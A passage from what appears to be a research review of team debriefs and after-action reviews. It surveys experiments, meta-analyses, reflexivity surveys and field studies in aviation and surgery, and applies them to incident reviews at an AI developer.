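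Teams that discussed both teamwork and the task improved more than teams that discussed only teamwork. So did teams with no set focus, which Mete had not expected. Members of the teams with no set focus also shared more information and backed one another up more than members of the teams told to discuss both. Tannenbaum and Salas, who write on team training, had warned against reviews that cover only the task, which gave Mete a practical reason to study teamwork. The results show that covering only teamwork can also be a mistake. They also suggest that an elaborate agenda may be no better than a few open questions. However, Mete had about 14 teams per condition and every team held a review, so the study could not show how much any of these reviews added.

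In the invented case, a review limited to teamwork might correctly conclude that the engineer and the product manager should talk more often, but it would leave the faulty tool unfixed.

*Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* describes an experiment with 120 people in 40 operating-room teams. Each team managed a simulated crisis, reviewed a video of its performance either by itself or with a trained instructor, and then managed a different crisis. Both groups improved by similar amounts. A company could take this as evidence that teams can run their own reviews, which would make frequent reviews much cheaper.

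The comparison can't show that either kind of review caused the improvement, since the teams might have handled the next crisis better just because they had been through the last one. It also doesn't show that a team could review a real accident as well by itself as with an outside facilitator. A facilitator may matter most when one member is more powerful than the rest, or when the team shares a mistaken explanation.

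### From the laboratory to a company

When experimenters randomly assign some teams to hold reviews, as in the fire-game experiment, the reviews are the only likely cause of a later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck. Surveys can't isolate the effect of reviews in this way, because teams that choose to reflect may already be better. Together, the experiments of Villado and Arthur, Jarrett, and Gurtner and colleagues are strong evidence that reviews can improve the performance of a team learning a new task.

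These experiments are less informative about how a review compares with other uses of a team's time. Muñoz and colleagues gave the control teams unrelated reading, which tests whether a review is better than doing nothing useful. A company will want to know whether an hour of review is worth more than an hour of testing software or fixing known faults. It may well be when the fault under review has already deleted customers' files, but the experiments cannot show that.

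Most participants were also students or trainees, who improve quickly and have few habits to unlearn. An experienced engineering team may gain less, as the theory of Schippers and colleagues implies. Megan Paul's 2021 research summary for child welfare agencies similarly notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training and that more research is needed in workplaces.

In most of these experiments, people did nearly the same task again soon afterwards. A soldier who learns to pace himself can use the lesson on the next route. Software engineers who fix a faulty deletion tool may never see that failure again, and the next incident may involve another tool and another team. They would need a lesson general enough to carry over but specific enough to act on, such as testing every tool on linked folders. The operating-room teams faced a different crisis after their review, but it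 was still in an operating room.

Laboratory tasks also have clear scores. Ellis and Davidi limit their findings to situations with definite right and wrong answers, though they expect them to hold where people get definite feedback on a matter of judgement. Ellis and colleagues cite experiments in which reflection without feedback on results was ineffective. An AI developer usually knows when an agent has deleted the wrong files. It may have no agreed answer when a model gives a customer poor advice and the customer never questions it, or when engineers disagree about whether a refusal was an error. In such cases the team has to agree on a standard before it can judge its performance.

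Studies in more realistic settings usually have weaker comparisons. Petrache's *From Cadet to Commander* (2025) examined reviews during a ten-day, battalion-level field exercise for final-year cadets at a Romanian military academy. A study of one exercise can describe how reviews work in the confusion of the field, but it can hardly show how the cadets would have done without them.

Almost nobody in these experiments had anything to lose, which is the difference that matters most for blame. A student who admitted to walking into a virtual fire risked some embarrassment. The stakes were most real in Ellis and Davidi's study, where a soldier who failed the final navigation exam could be dismissed from the unit. But both companies faced that threat, so it can't explain the difference between them, and nobody knows whether the soldiers would have been franker without it.

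None of the experiments described here varied both the threat of punishment and the use of reviews, which would be necessary to test whether blame spoils reviews. They mostly measured how well people learn from mistakes that everyone in the room could already see, unlike the engineer's unreported incident in the invented case.

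## How large the average effect is, and what the averages leave out

Most experiments on reviews are small, so luck alone could produce a large gain in one and none in the next. A meta-analysis reduces the role of luck by averaging the results of many studies, giving larger studies more weight. Researchers convert each result into a common unit, the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If teams that hold reviews average 55 points, other teams average 50 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5.

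The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested treating an effect size (d) of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. *Effective debriefings in the clinical setting*, a pilot study of anaesthesia staff, cautions against applying these labels rigidly, because a d of 0.1 can still mean a substantial fall in suicides. Similarly, a small d could mean a substantial fall in rare but serious failures of an AI system.

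### An average of 46 samples

Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli published the first meta-analysis of debriefs in 2013. They looked for studies that measured performance before and after a review and found 31, with 46 separate samples. The total sample size was 2,136, counting each team as one where a study scored teams rather than individuals. The average review lasted about 18 minutes, and participants typically held about three. Twenty-eight of the samples came from medicine, and none came from a software company.

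The average effect was d = 0.67, or 0.54 without three studies that had effects of 2.83, 3.81 and 4.71. An effect of 4.71 would mean that the average person who held a review outscored practically everyone who did not, which a short conversation is unlikely to achieve. The study with that effect used simulation to teach an ergonomic way of moving patients, so the figure probably reflects the whole course rather than the review alone. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found no common feature that explained the three results. They reported both averages but gave most attention to the higher one.

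The lower figure is safer to use. The three studies contributed only 5% of the people and teams but most of the variation in effects. When Tannenbaum and Cerasoli dropped them, the standard deviation of the effects, after allowing for chance differences between small samples, fell from 0.61 to 0.15. About 80% of true effects should lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the average, which gives a range of 0.35 to 0.73. The same calculation on all 46 samples gives a range of −0.11 to 1.45, which would mean that some reviews do harm. Apart from the three outlying studies, reviews in these studies helped by a moderate amount and fairly consistently.

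### What a "25% improvement" means

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe a d of 0.67 as a 25% improvement in performance, and other writers usually repeat the percentage. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* cites it for people who prepare for public health emergencies. *“A debriefer must be neutral” and other debriefing myths* uses the range of 20 to 25% to argue that hospitals should not treat debriefing as a luxury. Most readers would wrongly take the figure to mean that output rises by a quarter.

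The percentages in the meta-analysis match a calculation with the normal curve, the bell-shaped distribution that many sets of scores roughly follow. Let Φ(d) be the proportion of the control group that scores below a point d standard deviations above the group's average. Half the group scores below the average itself, so Φ(0) is 0.500. For the two estimates:

Φ(0.67) = 0.749, and 0.749 − 0.500 = 0.249, or about 25 points

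Φ(0.54) = 0.705, and 0.705 − 0.500 = 0.205, or about 21 points

With d at 0.67, the average team that holds reviews would stand at about the 75th percentile of teams that do not. With d at 0.54, it would stand at about the 71st.

How much output rises depends on how much teams differ to begin with. Suppose each team searches a program containing 100 planted faults, and teams without reviews find 50 on average. A team can overtake many others by finding a few more faults if most teams find about the same number, but it has to find many more if teams vary widely.

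| | d = 0.67 | d = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile of the average reviewed team among control teams | 75th | 71st |
| Chance that a random reviewed team beats a random control team | 68% | 65% |
| Faults found, if the standard deviation is 6 | 54.0 (up 8%) | 53.2 (up 6%) |
| Faults found, if the standard deviation is 15 | 60.1 (up 20%) | 58.1 (up 16%) |

The table assumes that both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. A company cannot tell from the effect size alone which of the last two rows applies to it, and this study would not support a manager's promise of 25% fewer incidents.

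### Where the average is higher or lower

The average benefit was much smaller in studies with objective measures of performance, such as simulator reports and game scores (d = 0.58), than in studies that relied on someone's rating (d = 1.07). Raters may know who held a review, and people who rate themselves always do. In the fire-game experiment by Muñoz and colleagues, students' ratings of their own learning did not match their scores. The objective figure is therefore more trustworthy, and it is also close to the average without the three outliers.

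Only six of the 46 samples came from real work, and their average effect was 0.56, against 0.70 for simulations. Without the three outliers, all of them simulations, the simulated average drops to 0.53, about the same as for real work. This suggests that laboratory results may carry over to the workplace, though six samples are few. The studies measured the performance of people and teams, not whether an organisation changed because of what they had learned. *Getting the most from after action reviews* reports no systematic research on whether reviews improve preparedness for public health emergencies, and relies on findings from other fields.

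The most impressive effect in the meta-analysis is a d of 1.20, for reviews meant to improve the team in studies that scored the team as a whole. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this match alignment and recommend it. But the figure came from only 176 teams in ten samples, including two of the three outliers. Without those two, d is 0.55, from 144 teams. When researchers scored the members of such teams individually, d was 0.41, so alignment still looks helpful, but only slightly. An AI developer that reviews incidents as a team to work better as a team should expect an effect near 0.55.

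Reviews led by a facilitator had an average effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for reviews without one. This comparison is weak because only two samples, with 53 people or teams between them, had no facilitator. All three outliers had a facilitator, and without them the facilitated average is 0.53. The apparent advantage of a detailed script also depended on the outliers. Highly structured reviews averaged 0.69 and moderately structured ones 0.54, but without the outliers they averaged 0.56 and 0.54. Video and other recordings made little difference (0.66 with them, 0.62 without), as in the experiments by Villado and Arthur and by Jarrett.

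### A larger average for a wider set of outcomes

Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, combined 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an average effect of d = 0.79. They note that this is larger than Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's estimate and the effects of some of the best training methods. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003) put the average for organisational training at 0.60 to 0.63. Winfred Arthur co-authored both papers and contributed to much of the research on reviews, including Villado's experiment and the study in Chile that had a null result.

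The new average covers more than performance, so it is not a better estimate of the same quantity. Megan Paul's summary for child welfare agencies lists the outcomes as attitudes (such as satisfaction and confidence), knowledge, processes (such as communication and leadership) and task performance. If the engineer and the product manager in the invented case left the review feeling more confident and communicating better, both changes would count towards an average like this one, even if the agent deleted another customer's files a month later. Better communication may well prevent failures, but greater confidence or satisfaction might not. A company that mainly wants fewer incidents should use the estimates for performance, which are lower.

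Keiser and Arthur tested four features of reviews and found two that consistently helped. One was alignment with either the individual or the team, which the earlier meta-analysis also found helpful. The other was an objective record of the event, such as a video. The second finding conflicts with both the earlier meta-analysis and the randomised experiments, where recordings added little.

Comparing studies is a poor way to judge the effect of recordings, because researchers who can afford them may also have better facilitators or simulators. In the experiments, teams with and without recordings did the same task under the same conditions, so the experimental result is more reliable.

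The results on who should lead a review are more useful. Teams did best when they led their own reviews, especially with an objective record to consult, while individuals did better with an expert. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's figures favour a facilitator, but include only two samples without one. In *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a small randomised study, teamwork scores rose by 1.2 points in the group with a facilitator and 1.4 in the group without, but the group with a facilitator rated its debriefing as more effective. Both results agree with the earlier experiment on operating-room teams.

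Highly structured reviews worked better than looser ones in the military, but the two worked about equally well in healthcare. Paul summarizes this as advice that structure is not important, which is wrong for the military. An AI developer has no direct evidence about which of the two settings it resembles. Keiser and Arthur conclude that the benefit depends on how several features combine, and they examined which features strengthen or weaken it in a second meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics* (2022).

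### Weak designs and missing studies

Twenty-nine of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples compared the same people or teams before and after their reviews, without a control group, so practice may account for some of the gain. Many of the other studies did not assign participants at random, so the teams that held reviews may have been better from the start.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli accept that readers should draw causal conclusions with care, but they point out that the two designs gave similar results after they removed outliers. The average effect was 0.56 for before-and-after studies and 0.52 for studies with a control group. If practice explained most of the gain, the before-and-after studies should have shown a much larger effect. This argument holds if the control groups practised as much as the groups that held reviews, but in some studies, such as that of Wayne and colleagues, they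 did not.

In some of the studies, such as Ellis and Davidi's, every group had reviews. Another of these, a 2009 experiment by Welke and colleagues, compared a personal debrief with a standard multimedia one.

The larger meta-analysis has similar problems. In an appraisal for teachers and trainers, the Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates its quality as "on the lower side", noting that it mixes quasi-experimental and before-and-after studies and does not analyse how much the true effect varies between studies.

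*The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) is a stricter meta-analysis that included only controlled experiments. Across 51 articles and 8,439 participants, it found medium-sized gains in both teamwork and team performance. It covered teamwork training in general, so it cannot show how much reviews contribute, but it does show that gains of this size can hold up in better-designed studies.

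The other worry is publication bias. Researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect, so an average of published studies can be too high. *Meta-Analysis in Organizational Research* (Morris, 2023) discusses incomplete reporting and skewed samples of findings as problems for the whole field. A search of journals would miss a disappointing study like Cradick's thesis. Only two of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 31 studies were unpublished.

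They give three reasons to think the bias is small. A plot of effects against sample size showed no obvious gap where small, disappointing studies should have been. The two unpublished studies had an average effect of 0.77, slightly above the 0.67 for published ones. They also calculated how many missing samples with no effect would be needed to pull the average down to a given target:

missing samples = number of samples × (average d ÷ target d − 1)

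With 46 samples and an average d of 0.67, it would take 108 missing samples to bring the average down to 0.20, a small effect, but only 16 to bring it down to 0.50, a medium one. When the same formula is applied to the 43 samples without the outliers, those numbers fall to 73 and about three, so a handful of missing samples could move the average from just above medium to just below.

The other two reasons are weaker. Two unpublished studies are too few to show much about the others, as Tannenbaum and Cerasoli admit. Smaller samples also tended to show larger effects, which is what publication bias would produce, although the correlation was weak (−0.20) and could easily be chance. However, at least one disappointing study was published and included in the average, since its title refers to the "inefficacy" of simulator training for anaesthetists. According to ACU, Keiser and Arthur's checks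 for publication bias gave mixed results.

The averages are also little help in judging how long the benefit lasts, which matters because an engineer may not need the lesson of an incident until a year later. Muñoz and colleagues observe that few studies look beyond the period immediately after training. This gap is common in research on skills. In a meta-analysis of skill loss that they cite, only three of 111 samples were retested after 90 days or more.

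### Punitive reviews are missing by definition

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a meeting as a debrief only if it had four elements. Participants had to work things out for themselves instead of listening to a verdict, discuss a specific event, and draw on more than one source of information. The meeting also had to have "developmental intent", meaning that it was non-punitive and meant mainly to help people improve. They excluded performance appraisals and any other meeting held mainly to evaluate people.

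Tannenbaum and Cerasoli justify the fourth element of their definition with research on appraisals. Raters judge less accurately when they know administrative decisions depend on their ratings. Employees who expect punishment become defensive, share less information and are less open to feedback. These findings support the theory that blame spoils reviews, but Tannenbaum and Cerasoli could not test it because they had made it part of their definition.

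The regression for separating the effects of reflection and safety shows what is missing. If every team in the meta-analysis was safe, its average estimates only the gain for safe teams, b1 + b3. Very different values of b1 and b3 produce the same 0.54:

| If blame… | Gain when exposed to blame (b1) | Extra gain when safe (b3) | Gain in the meta-analysis (b1 + b3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes no difference | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
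| spoils reviews completely | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| makes people think harder | 0.80 | −0.26 | 0.54 |

More studies of the same kind would make the last column more precise but would not help anyone choose between the rows. Keiser and Arthur's larger collection does not help with that choice either, because the four features they tested were alignment, recordings, facilitation and structure. An AI developer that lets managers use what staff disclose in a review cannot assume a gain of 0.54, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli left out meetings of that kind.

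Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's definition also covers the purpose of a review, but participants may not believe in that purpose. The average combines Ellis and Davidi's soldiers, who could lose their places in the unit, with students who risked at most a low score. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli did not compare people who felt safe with people who did not.

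## Surveys of working teams: do reflective teams do better

Unlike the meta-analyses of reviews, surveys of reflexivity study working teams as they are, including teams whose members fear their managers. Researchers ask how much each team reflects and check whether that correlates with how well it performs. It usually does, and the correlation looks stronger than the experiments would suggest, though good teams may simply reflect more.

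### Measuring a habit with a questionnaire

Most researchers use some version of a questionnaire that Carter and West published in 1998 in a study of BBC television production teams. The original has 16 items, which cover task reflexivity (how a team examines its goals and methods) and social reflexivity (how members support one another and handle conflict).

A 2025 survey, *How does team reflexivity affect new generation employee cooperative behavior in China*, uses five of the task items, including "The team often reviews its objectives" and "We regularly discuss whether the team is working effectively together". Members rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers average the ratings across the team. These two items measure whether a team talks, but West's definition also requires it to adapt.

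Many researchers drop the social items because they doubt the items measure anything stable. This choice affects what a survey can show about blame, because the social items come closest to measuring psychological safety. A researcher who uses all 16 items counts a supportive climate as part of reflexivity, and so cannot test whether that climate changes how much reflection helps. Using only the task items means measuring climate separately.

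Team members also disagree about how much their team reflects. Yang, Schloemer and colleagues (2020), in *Why and When Team Reflexivity Contributes to Team Performance*, surveyed 194 people in 82 Chinese start-ups. Each person answered the five items on reflection very consistently (a reliability of 0.92 out of 1), but the reliability of the team averages was only 0.30, meaning that less than a third of the variation in those averages came from real differences between teams. That much noise can hide a real link between reflection and performance.

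Researchers then compare reflexivity with a measure of performance. The best measures come from outside the team, such as a manager's rating or sales figures. Some researchers ask team members to rate their own team's performance, which is easier but much less convincing.

### How strong the link is

The researchers usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. Yin, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team reflexivity and team resources development, team resources utilization*, pooled 96 samples with 9,052 teams. They also corrected the correlations upwards, because imperfect questionnaires make a link look weaker than it is. The standard correction is:

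corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

For example, if both measures have a reliability of 0.88, an observed correlation of 0.44 becomes 0.50. Yin and colleagues' results were as follows.

| Outcome | Samples | Teams | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 23 | 2,078 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
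| Creativity (producing new ideas) | 28 | 2,484 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| Innovation (putting ideas into practice) | 23 | 2,862 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.49 |

These are large correlations by the standards of research on teams. To compare them with the experiments, take teams one standard deviation above the average in reflexivity and teams one standard deviation below it. With a correlation r, the gap between their performance is:

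d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) = 1.00 ÷ 0.866 = 1.15, when r is 0.50

That is about twice the 0.54 from Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's studies without the outliers. The comparison is rough, because the gap between a very reflective team and a very unreflective one may be wider than the gap between holding a few short reviews and holding none. A years-long habit could also have a larger effect than 18 minutes of discussion. But part of the difference probably comes from the weaknesses of surveys.

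The link is weakest for innovation. A team that reflects may find it easier to think of a change than to make one. If so, a post-incident review could produce recommendations that nobody carries out. However, the studies of creativity and the studies of innovation mostly covered different teams.

The size of the link also varies widely across samples. For task performance, the corrected correlations had a standard deviation of 0.21, so about two-thirds of them should lie between 0.29 and 0.71. Chance accounts for less than a fifth of that variation. Yin and colleagues found no sign that small studies with weak results were missing, but that check can't detect a bias that all the studies share.

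They also tested two possible reasons why reflective teams do better. Reflection may build a team's abilities, such as shared knowledge and a willingness to speak up, or it may make members more motivated, satisfied and confident. Abilities explained more of the link with creativity (0.27 against 0.10), while motivation explained more of the link with task performance (0.29 against 0.18).

The result for task performance does not fit well with the theory of the team as an information processor, which suggests that abilities should matter most. But the result rests on few samples, with only five linking motivation to task performance and three linking abilities to it. Satisfaction and confidence may also result from good performance, in which case they cannot explain it.

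### Psychological safety in the pooled evidence

Yin and colleagues did not test psychological safety, either as an antecedent or as a moderator. Their list of abilities includes the related one of speaking up, but they treat it as a result of reflection. One of the studies they pooled, by Zhang and You (2014), tested a moderation model of reflexivity, psychological safety and innovation. A meta-analysis of simple correlations leaves out that kind of result because it keeps only the overall correlation between reflexivity and innovation.

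Yin and colleagues tested whether national culture changes the strength of the link. They report a stronger link in more collectivist countries and in countries with higher power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power. The power distance result is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of superiors spoils reflection.

For task performance, neither result is significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.09 for both). Yin and colleagues ran 20 such tests, and three were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The estimated effect of power distance is also modest, since the correlation rises by 0.04 for every ten points on a country's score. That score is a poor guide to whether a particular engineer trusts a particular manager. The finding is a reason not to assume that deference ruins reflection, but it doesn't show that blame is harmless.

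There is broader evidence for psychological safety as a precursor to reflexivity. *Humble Leadership and Team Innovation*, a 2022 paper, lists it among the proposed causes, along with clear goals, moderate time pressure and tasks that require members to depend on one another. Marlow and Lacerenza's *A Meta‐Analysis of the Team Learning Pathway* pooled 198 samples with 15,536 teams and found that teams with more psychological safety learn more, though learning was more strongly linked to a team's belief in its own abilities. Team learning overlaps with reflexivity but is a broader concept.

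*A meta-analysis of team reflexivity* (Leblanc, Harvey and Rousseau, 2024) covers antecedents, outcomes and boundary conditions, and its subjects include psychological safety.

### When reflection pays

Although the average correlation is 0.50, some teams gain a lot from reflection and others gain nothing. Several researchers have tried to tell the two apart.

Whether reflection helps a team seems to depend on its earlier results. In *To reflect or not to reflect*, Schippers, Homan and van Knippenberg (2013) measured the performance of 73 teams early on and again at the end. Reflexivity went with better final performance mainly in teams that had started badly, apparently because the reflective ones learned more. In a hypothetical example, weak teams start at 40 points and strong teams at 70. Reflective weak teams would finish at 60 and unreflective ones at 50, while strong teams would finish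 at about 75 either way.

This design is better than a single survey because it accounts for where each team started. Teams that begin badly tend to improve anyway, since some were only unlucky, but that applies to reflective and unreflective teams alike. Strong teams may have had less room to improve. The teams were not randomly assigned to reflect, so the reflective weak teams may also have been more motivated.

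The result does not necessarily conflict with Ellis and Davidi's argument that a formal review adds most after a success, because they compared events, whereas Schippers, Homan and van Knippenberg compared teams. A weak engineering team can still have a smooth launch. For an AI developer, the study of 73 teams supports regular reviews in teams that keep having trouble more strongly than it supports a review after every incident. Teams in repeated trouble may also be the least willing to talk frankly, since Ellis and colleagues suggest that people feel less safe after a failure.

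In the doctoral thesis *Faut-il réfléchir pour être performant en groupe* (University of Neuchâtel), Facchin (2008) tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In a survey of 84 teams, reflexivity improved performance more when the team's tasks were varied. It also increased innovation more when teams had the autonomy to act on their conclusions. An incident team that can recommend delaying a release but cannot delay it may therefore gain little from its review.

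In a second survey, of 101 teams, Facchin asked whether members already knew who was good at what. Reflexivity improved performance only in teams whose members had less specialised knowledge to offer one another. Facchin found this pattern both when members rated the team's performance and when managers did, so it does not depend on teams overrating themselves. It suggests that a new team, or one that has just absorbed another, has more to gain from a review than a team whose members already know one another's expertise.

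Schippers and colleagues predicted that reflection makes teams more innovative when their work is demanding, and their study of 98 primary health care teams in the United Kingdom supported this.

Members also need a shared interest in the result. Facchin cites De Dreu's 2007 finding that the effects of reflexivity depend on cooperative outcome interdependence, the extent to which members succeed or fail together. Blame could spoil a review by removing that shared interest. If a company will punish one person for an incident, each participant is better off if the group blames someone else. In the invented case, the engineer and the product manager, who were working from different plans, could each have avoided punishment by blaming the other.

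Yang and colleagues looked at whether members bring different information. Their 82 start-ups are a useful test because the measure of performance was sales growth rather than anyone's opinion. Reflexivity and sales growth had a correlation of −0.01, which is practically nothing. Yang and colleagues still found a small indirect link, in which reflective teams made better decisions and teams that made better decisions grew faster. With all other things equal, a team one point higher on the five-point reflexivity scale scored 0.26 points higher on decision quality. Each point of decision quality went with an increase of 0.25 in the measure of growth:

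indirect link = 0.26 × 0.25 = 0.065

The remaining relationship between reflexivity and growth was slightly negative (−0.10) and cancelled out the indirect link, though it could easily be due to chance. Perhaps reflection takes time that start-ups would otherwise spend on selling.

The link with decision quality appeared only in teams whose members came from different backgrounds, and even there it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Yang and colleagues measured background by how rich or poor each person's family had been, which is very different from the gap in knowledge between an engineer and a support worker. The study therefore gives only weak support for inviting a mixture of people to a post-incident review. The invented case gives a stronger reason, because each participant knew a different part of what had happened.

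### Why the correlation may mislead

Much of the survey evidence comes from people rating both their own team's habits and its results. A happy team may give high marks to everything. If a team's general mood accounted for 30% of the variation in its answers about reflection and 30% in its answers about performance, the two sets of answers would have a correlation of 0.30 even if reflection had no effect on performance. Averaging across members does not solve this, because members share the team's mood.

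Managers' ratings and sales figures avoid that problem, but something else may still cause both reflection and good results. A team with a manageable workload, for example, has time both to reflect and to do its job properly. If a manageable workload had a correlation of 0.6 with both reflexivity and performance, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.36 between them.

Several recent surveys treat reflexivity as a link between management and results. *Transformational leadership and project success* (2025) argues that inspiring leaders reflect openly, that their teams copy them, and that projects then go better. *Unveiling the impact of high-involvement work practices on team creativity* (2025) starts with personnel policies instead, and *A multilevel perspective of developmental feedback and employee creativity* (2026) starts with helpful feedback. These explanations are all plausible,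 but a leader who encourages reflection probably also hires well, sets clear goals and protects the team from interruptions. A survey cannot easily separate the effects of these practices from the effect of reflection, so good management could explain both the reflection and the better results.

Reflection may also make people feel safe, as Ellis and colleagues proposed. *The influence of team reflexivity on employee’s feedback-seeking behavior* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people in reflexive teams feel supported when they ask for feedback. *Team Reflexivity and Boundary-Spanning* (2026) examines when reflective teams go on to work with people outside the team. This question matters more to a large company, because the lesson of an incident often needs to reach a team that had no part in it.

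Performance can also affect reported reflexivity, because a team that has just had a good year has reason to describe its meetings as thoughtful. The start-up study by Yang and colleagues leaves room for this despite its careful design. The researchers measured reflexivity about five months before they asked chief executives for sales figures, but those figures covered the previous two years, so roughly 19 of the 24 months of growth came before the reflexivity survey.

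At AI developers, reverse causation would probably make reviews look harmful instead of helpful. Companies hold reviews because something has failed, so the teams with the most incidents will also hold the most reviews. A manager who compared teams could conclude that reviews cause incidents. The manager would learn more by following each team over time, as Schippers, Homan and van Knippenberg did, and checking whether teams with similar early records have fewer repeat failures when they review more.

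## Field studies of reviews after real events in the military, hospitals and software

Some researchers have studied teams that review real missions, operations and cardiac arrests. These teams resemble an AI developer's staff more closely than students playing a computer game do, because their mistakes could kill someone or end a career. But hospitals and air forces choose when to introduce reviews, and often make other changes at the same time, so researchers usually struggle to tell what effect the reviews had.

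### Fighter pilots and Army units

*How Organizations Learn* (Ron, Lipshitz and Popper, 2006) is a study of an Israeli F-16 squadron that spends 40 to 50% of a flying day on reviews. Crews fly for 30 to 60 minutes, then spend about 45 minutes reviewing the flight in a small group. The formation leader runs this review regardless of rank, so a junior pilot may question a senior one. Each aircraft carries a video recorder, and the group searches every recording for errors, their causes and better alternatives. At the end of the day, the whole squadron meets for an hour to discuss common or dangerous errors.

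Ron and colleagues watched some of these reviews and interviewed 13 pilots and navigators, about 30% of the squadron's aircrew. The aircrew considered the reviews indispensable, and one said that without the video they would miss about 40% of what happened. Recordings added little in the laboratory experiments, but they may help pilots more because each pilot sees a fast fight from only one cockpit.

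When an air force crew narrowly avoids an accident, a headquarters unit reviews the event, sends the recording and the lessons to every squadron concerned, and changes the procedures if necessary. Ron and colleagues contrast this with a ship's navigation team, described by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, that invented a new routine when the ship lost power. Nobody wrote the routine down, and the navy lost it when the team's two members left the service.

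The commander also uses the squadron's daily meeting to reprimand people for breaking safety rules. Aircrew talk of learning to "fly the post-flight review", meaning to fly in a way that will look good to colleagues afterwards. This may make them better pilots, or it may only make them more careful about what the camera records.

Ron and colleagues chose the squadron partly because they expected its commander to cooperate, and the air force hand-picks its pilots and drops many of them during training. But 24 flight-school instructors who answered a questionnaire about the findings mostly agreed with them, so the description probably fits other Israeli fighter squadrons. The study can't show that reviews make pilots better, because it had no comparison squadron and no measure of flying performance.

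Army units have found the method harder to sustain. According to The Systems Thinker's *Emergent Learning in Action*, the early reviews at the National Training Center were still the kind of critique the Army had wanted to escape. Units spent 14 days there in mock desert combat, with perhaps four hours of sleep between rounds of battles and reviews. More than twenty years later, Salter and Klein still saw trainers lecturing.

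Allen and colleagues describe a Navy method that improved performance both in the laboratory and aboard ships. A leader briefs a team, observes its work and then guides its members through a review of their own teamwork. Allen and colleagues also cite studies of crew resource management, which trains flight crews to use all the people, information and equipment available to them. Crews whose training included debriefs coordinated better, and in one study they performed better on missions. But the debriefs were only one part of the course, and Allen and colleagues note that this literature does not fully describe how crews ran them.

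### Surgical teams that borrowed the pilots' method

Surgeons have tested the Israeli air force's method more rigorously. Vashdi, Bamberger and colleagues (2007), in *Briefing-debriefing*, worked with the surgical departments of a large Israeli hospital to adapt it. They wanted staff to speak openly regardless of status and look for faults in the system, and hoped this would produce double-loop learning. At that stage they offered only propositions about how the method might improve care.

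Vashdi, Bamberger and Erez (2013), in *Can Surgical Teams Ever Learn?*, reported a trial in nine surgical wards. Managers sorted the wards into three sets of three that did similar work, and the researchers picked one ward at random from each set for training. In the trained wards, a surgeon was to lead a briefing before each operation and a debrief after it. The debrief covered what had happened, what problems had arisen, how far the team had met its goals, what had kept it from fully meeting them, and what to do differently.

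Medical students who did not know which wards had received the training watched 250 randomly selected operations over four months. Surgeons from the trained wards performed 135 of them. The students timed each operation, and the researchers compared it with the average for the same type of operation in the same ward before the training. Operations took 0.89 times that average in the trained wards and 1.12 times in the others, which makes the trained wards about 20% faster:

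(1.12 − 0.89) ÷ 1.12 = 0.21

About half of the gap arose because the untrained wards had become slower, perhaps by chance or because their mix of patients changed. With only three trained wards, a few fast surgeons could also account for some of the gap. Vashdi and colleagues also scored each team by how many debriefs its members had attended and how regularly. Teams with higher scores finished sooner, even after the analysis allowed for differences between head surgeons.

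That result is useful because fewer than 5% of the teams had exactly the same members. A nurse might debrief with one surgeon on Monday and operate with another on Tuesday, so the nurse had to be able to apply any lesson in a different team. Vashdi and colleagues argue that people can do this best when a team discusses roles, such as what a surgeon needs from an anaesthetist, instead of particular people. They say IT response teams and software development teams form and dissolve in the same way. In the invented case, the tester might never work with the same engineer again, but could still keep testing linked folders on the next team.

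The training did not reduce mistakes overall. The students recorded any irregularity in the surgery that put the patient at actual or potential risk, such as a mismatch between the counts of surgical pads before and after. They found at least one in 43% of operations, and trained and untrained wards had practically the same number. In simple operations, teams made about 5% fewer mistakes for each standard deviation of debrief experience, but this could be due to chance. In average and complex operations, there was no link between debrief experience and mistakes.

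Vashdi and colleagues suggest that lessons about the work itself carry over best between similar cases, and complex operations are less alike. If they are right, reviews will do least to prevent the serious, unusual incidents that an AI developer most wants to avoid.

In the trained wards, surgeons who held debriefs more often also had slightly more adverse events (a correlation of 0.18). This is probably because surgeons were more willing to hold a debrief when an operation had gone badly, not because debriefs caused the adverse events. The same reverse causation could make an AI developer's reviews look harmful.

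### Deaths after surgery in 108 hospitals

Few patients die after an operation, so detecting a change in the death rate takes a very large study. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, analysed 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals run by the Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the US military.

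The administration began a national training programme in 2006, with methods adapted from crew resource management. Each hospital prepared for two months, closed its operating rooms for a day so that whole teams could train together, and received coaching by telephone for a year. Staff learned to challenge one another when they saw a risk. They also had to use checklists to brief before operations and debrief afterwards.

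In the 74 hospitals that had the training, deaths fell by 18% in a year, from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations. In the 34 not yet trained, they fell by 7%, from 15 to 14 per 1,000, which could be chance. After matching similar hospitals, Neily and colleagues estimated that the decline was about 50% greater in the trained group, with a plausible range of 10% to 107%. Deaths fell by a further 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each additional quarter a hospital had taken part.

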